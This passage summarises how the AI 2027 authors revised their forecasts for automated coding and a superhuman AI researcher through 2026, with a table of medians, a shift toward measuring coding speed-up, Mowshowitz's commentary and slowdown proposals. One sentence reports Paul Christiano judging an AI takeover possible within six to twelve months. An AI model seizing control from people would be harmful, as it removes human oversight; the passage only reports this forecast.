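The writers of *AI 2027* moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
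| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for automated coding more than a year earlier. The change in November was larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than a superhuman coder. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

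*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up coding work, and less to revenue or time horizons. The team thinks it is clearer what speed-up would correspond to automated coding than what revenue or time horizon would. But it accepts that the speed-up is harder to measure than time horizons, so a single new estimate can change the forecast a lot.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought the new dates had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano considered an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months.

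Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a slowdown would leave the forecast for 2027 untested. They are also trying to bring one about. Eight days after the update, AI Futures Project published a proposal for slowing the most advanced AI development, and in early December Amodei followed his September essay with a second one, on legislation, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.
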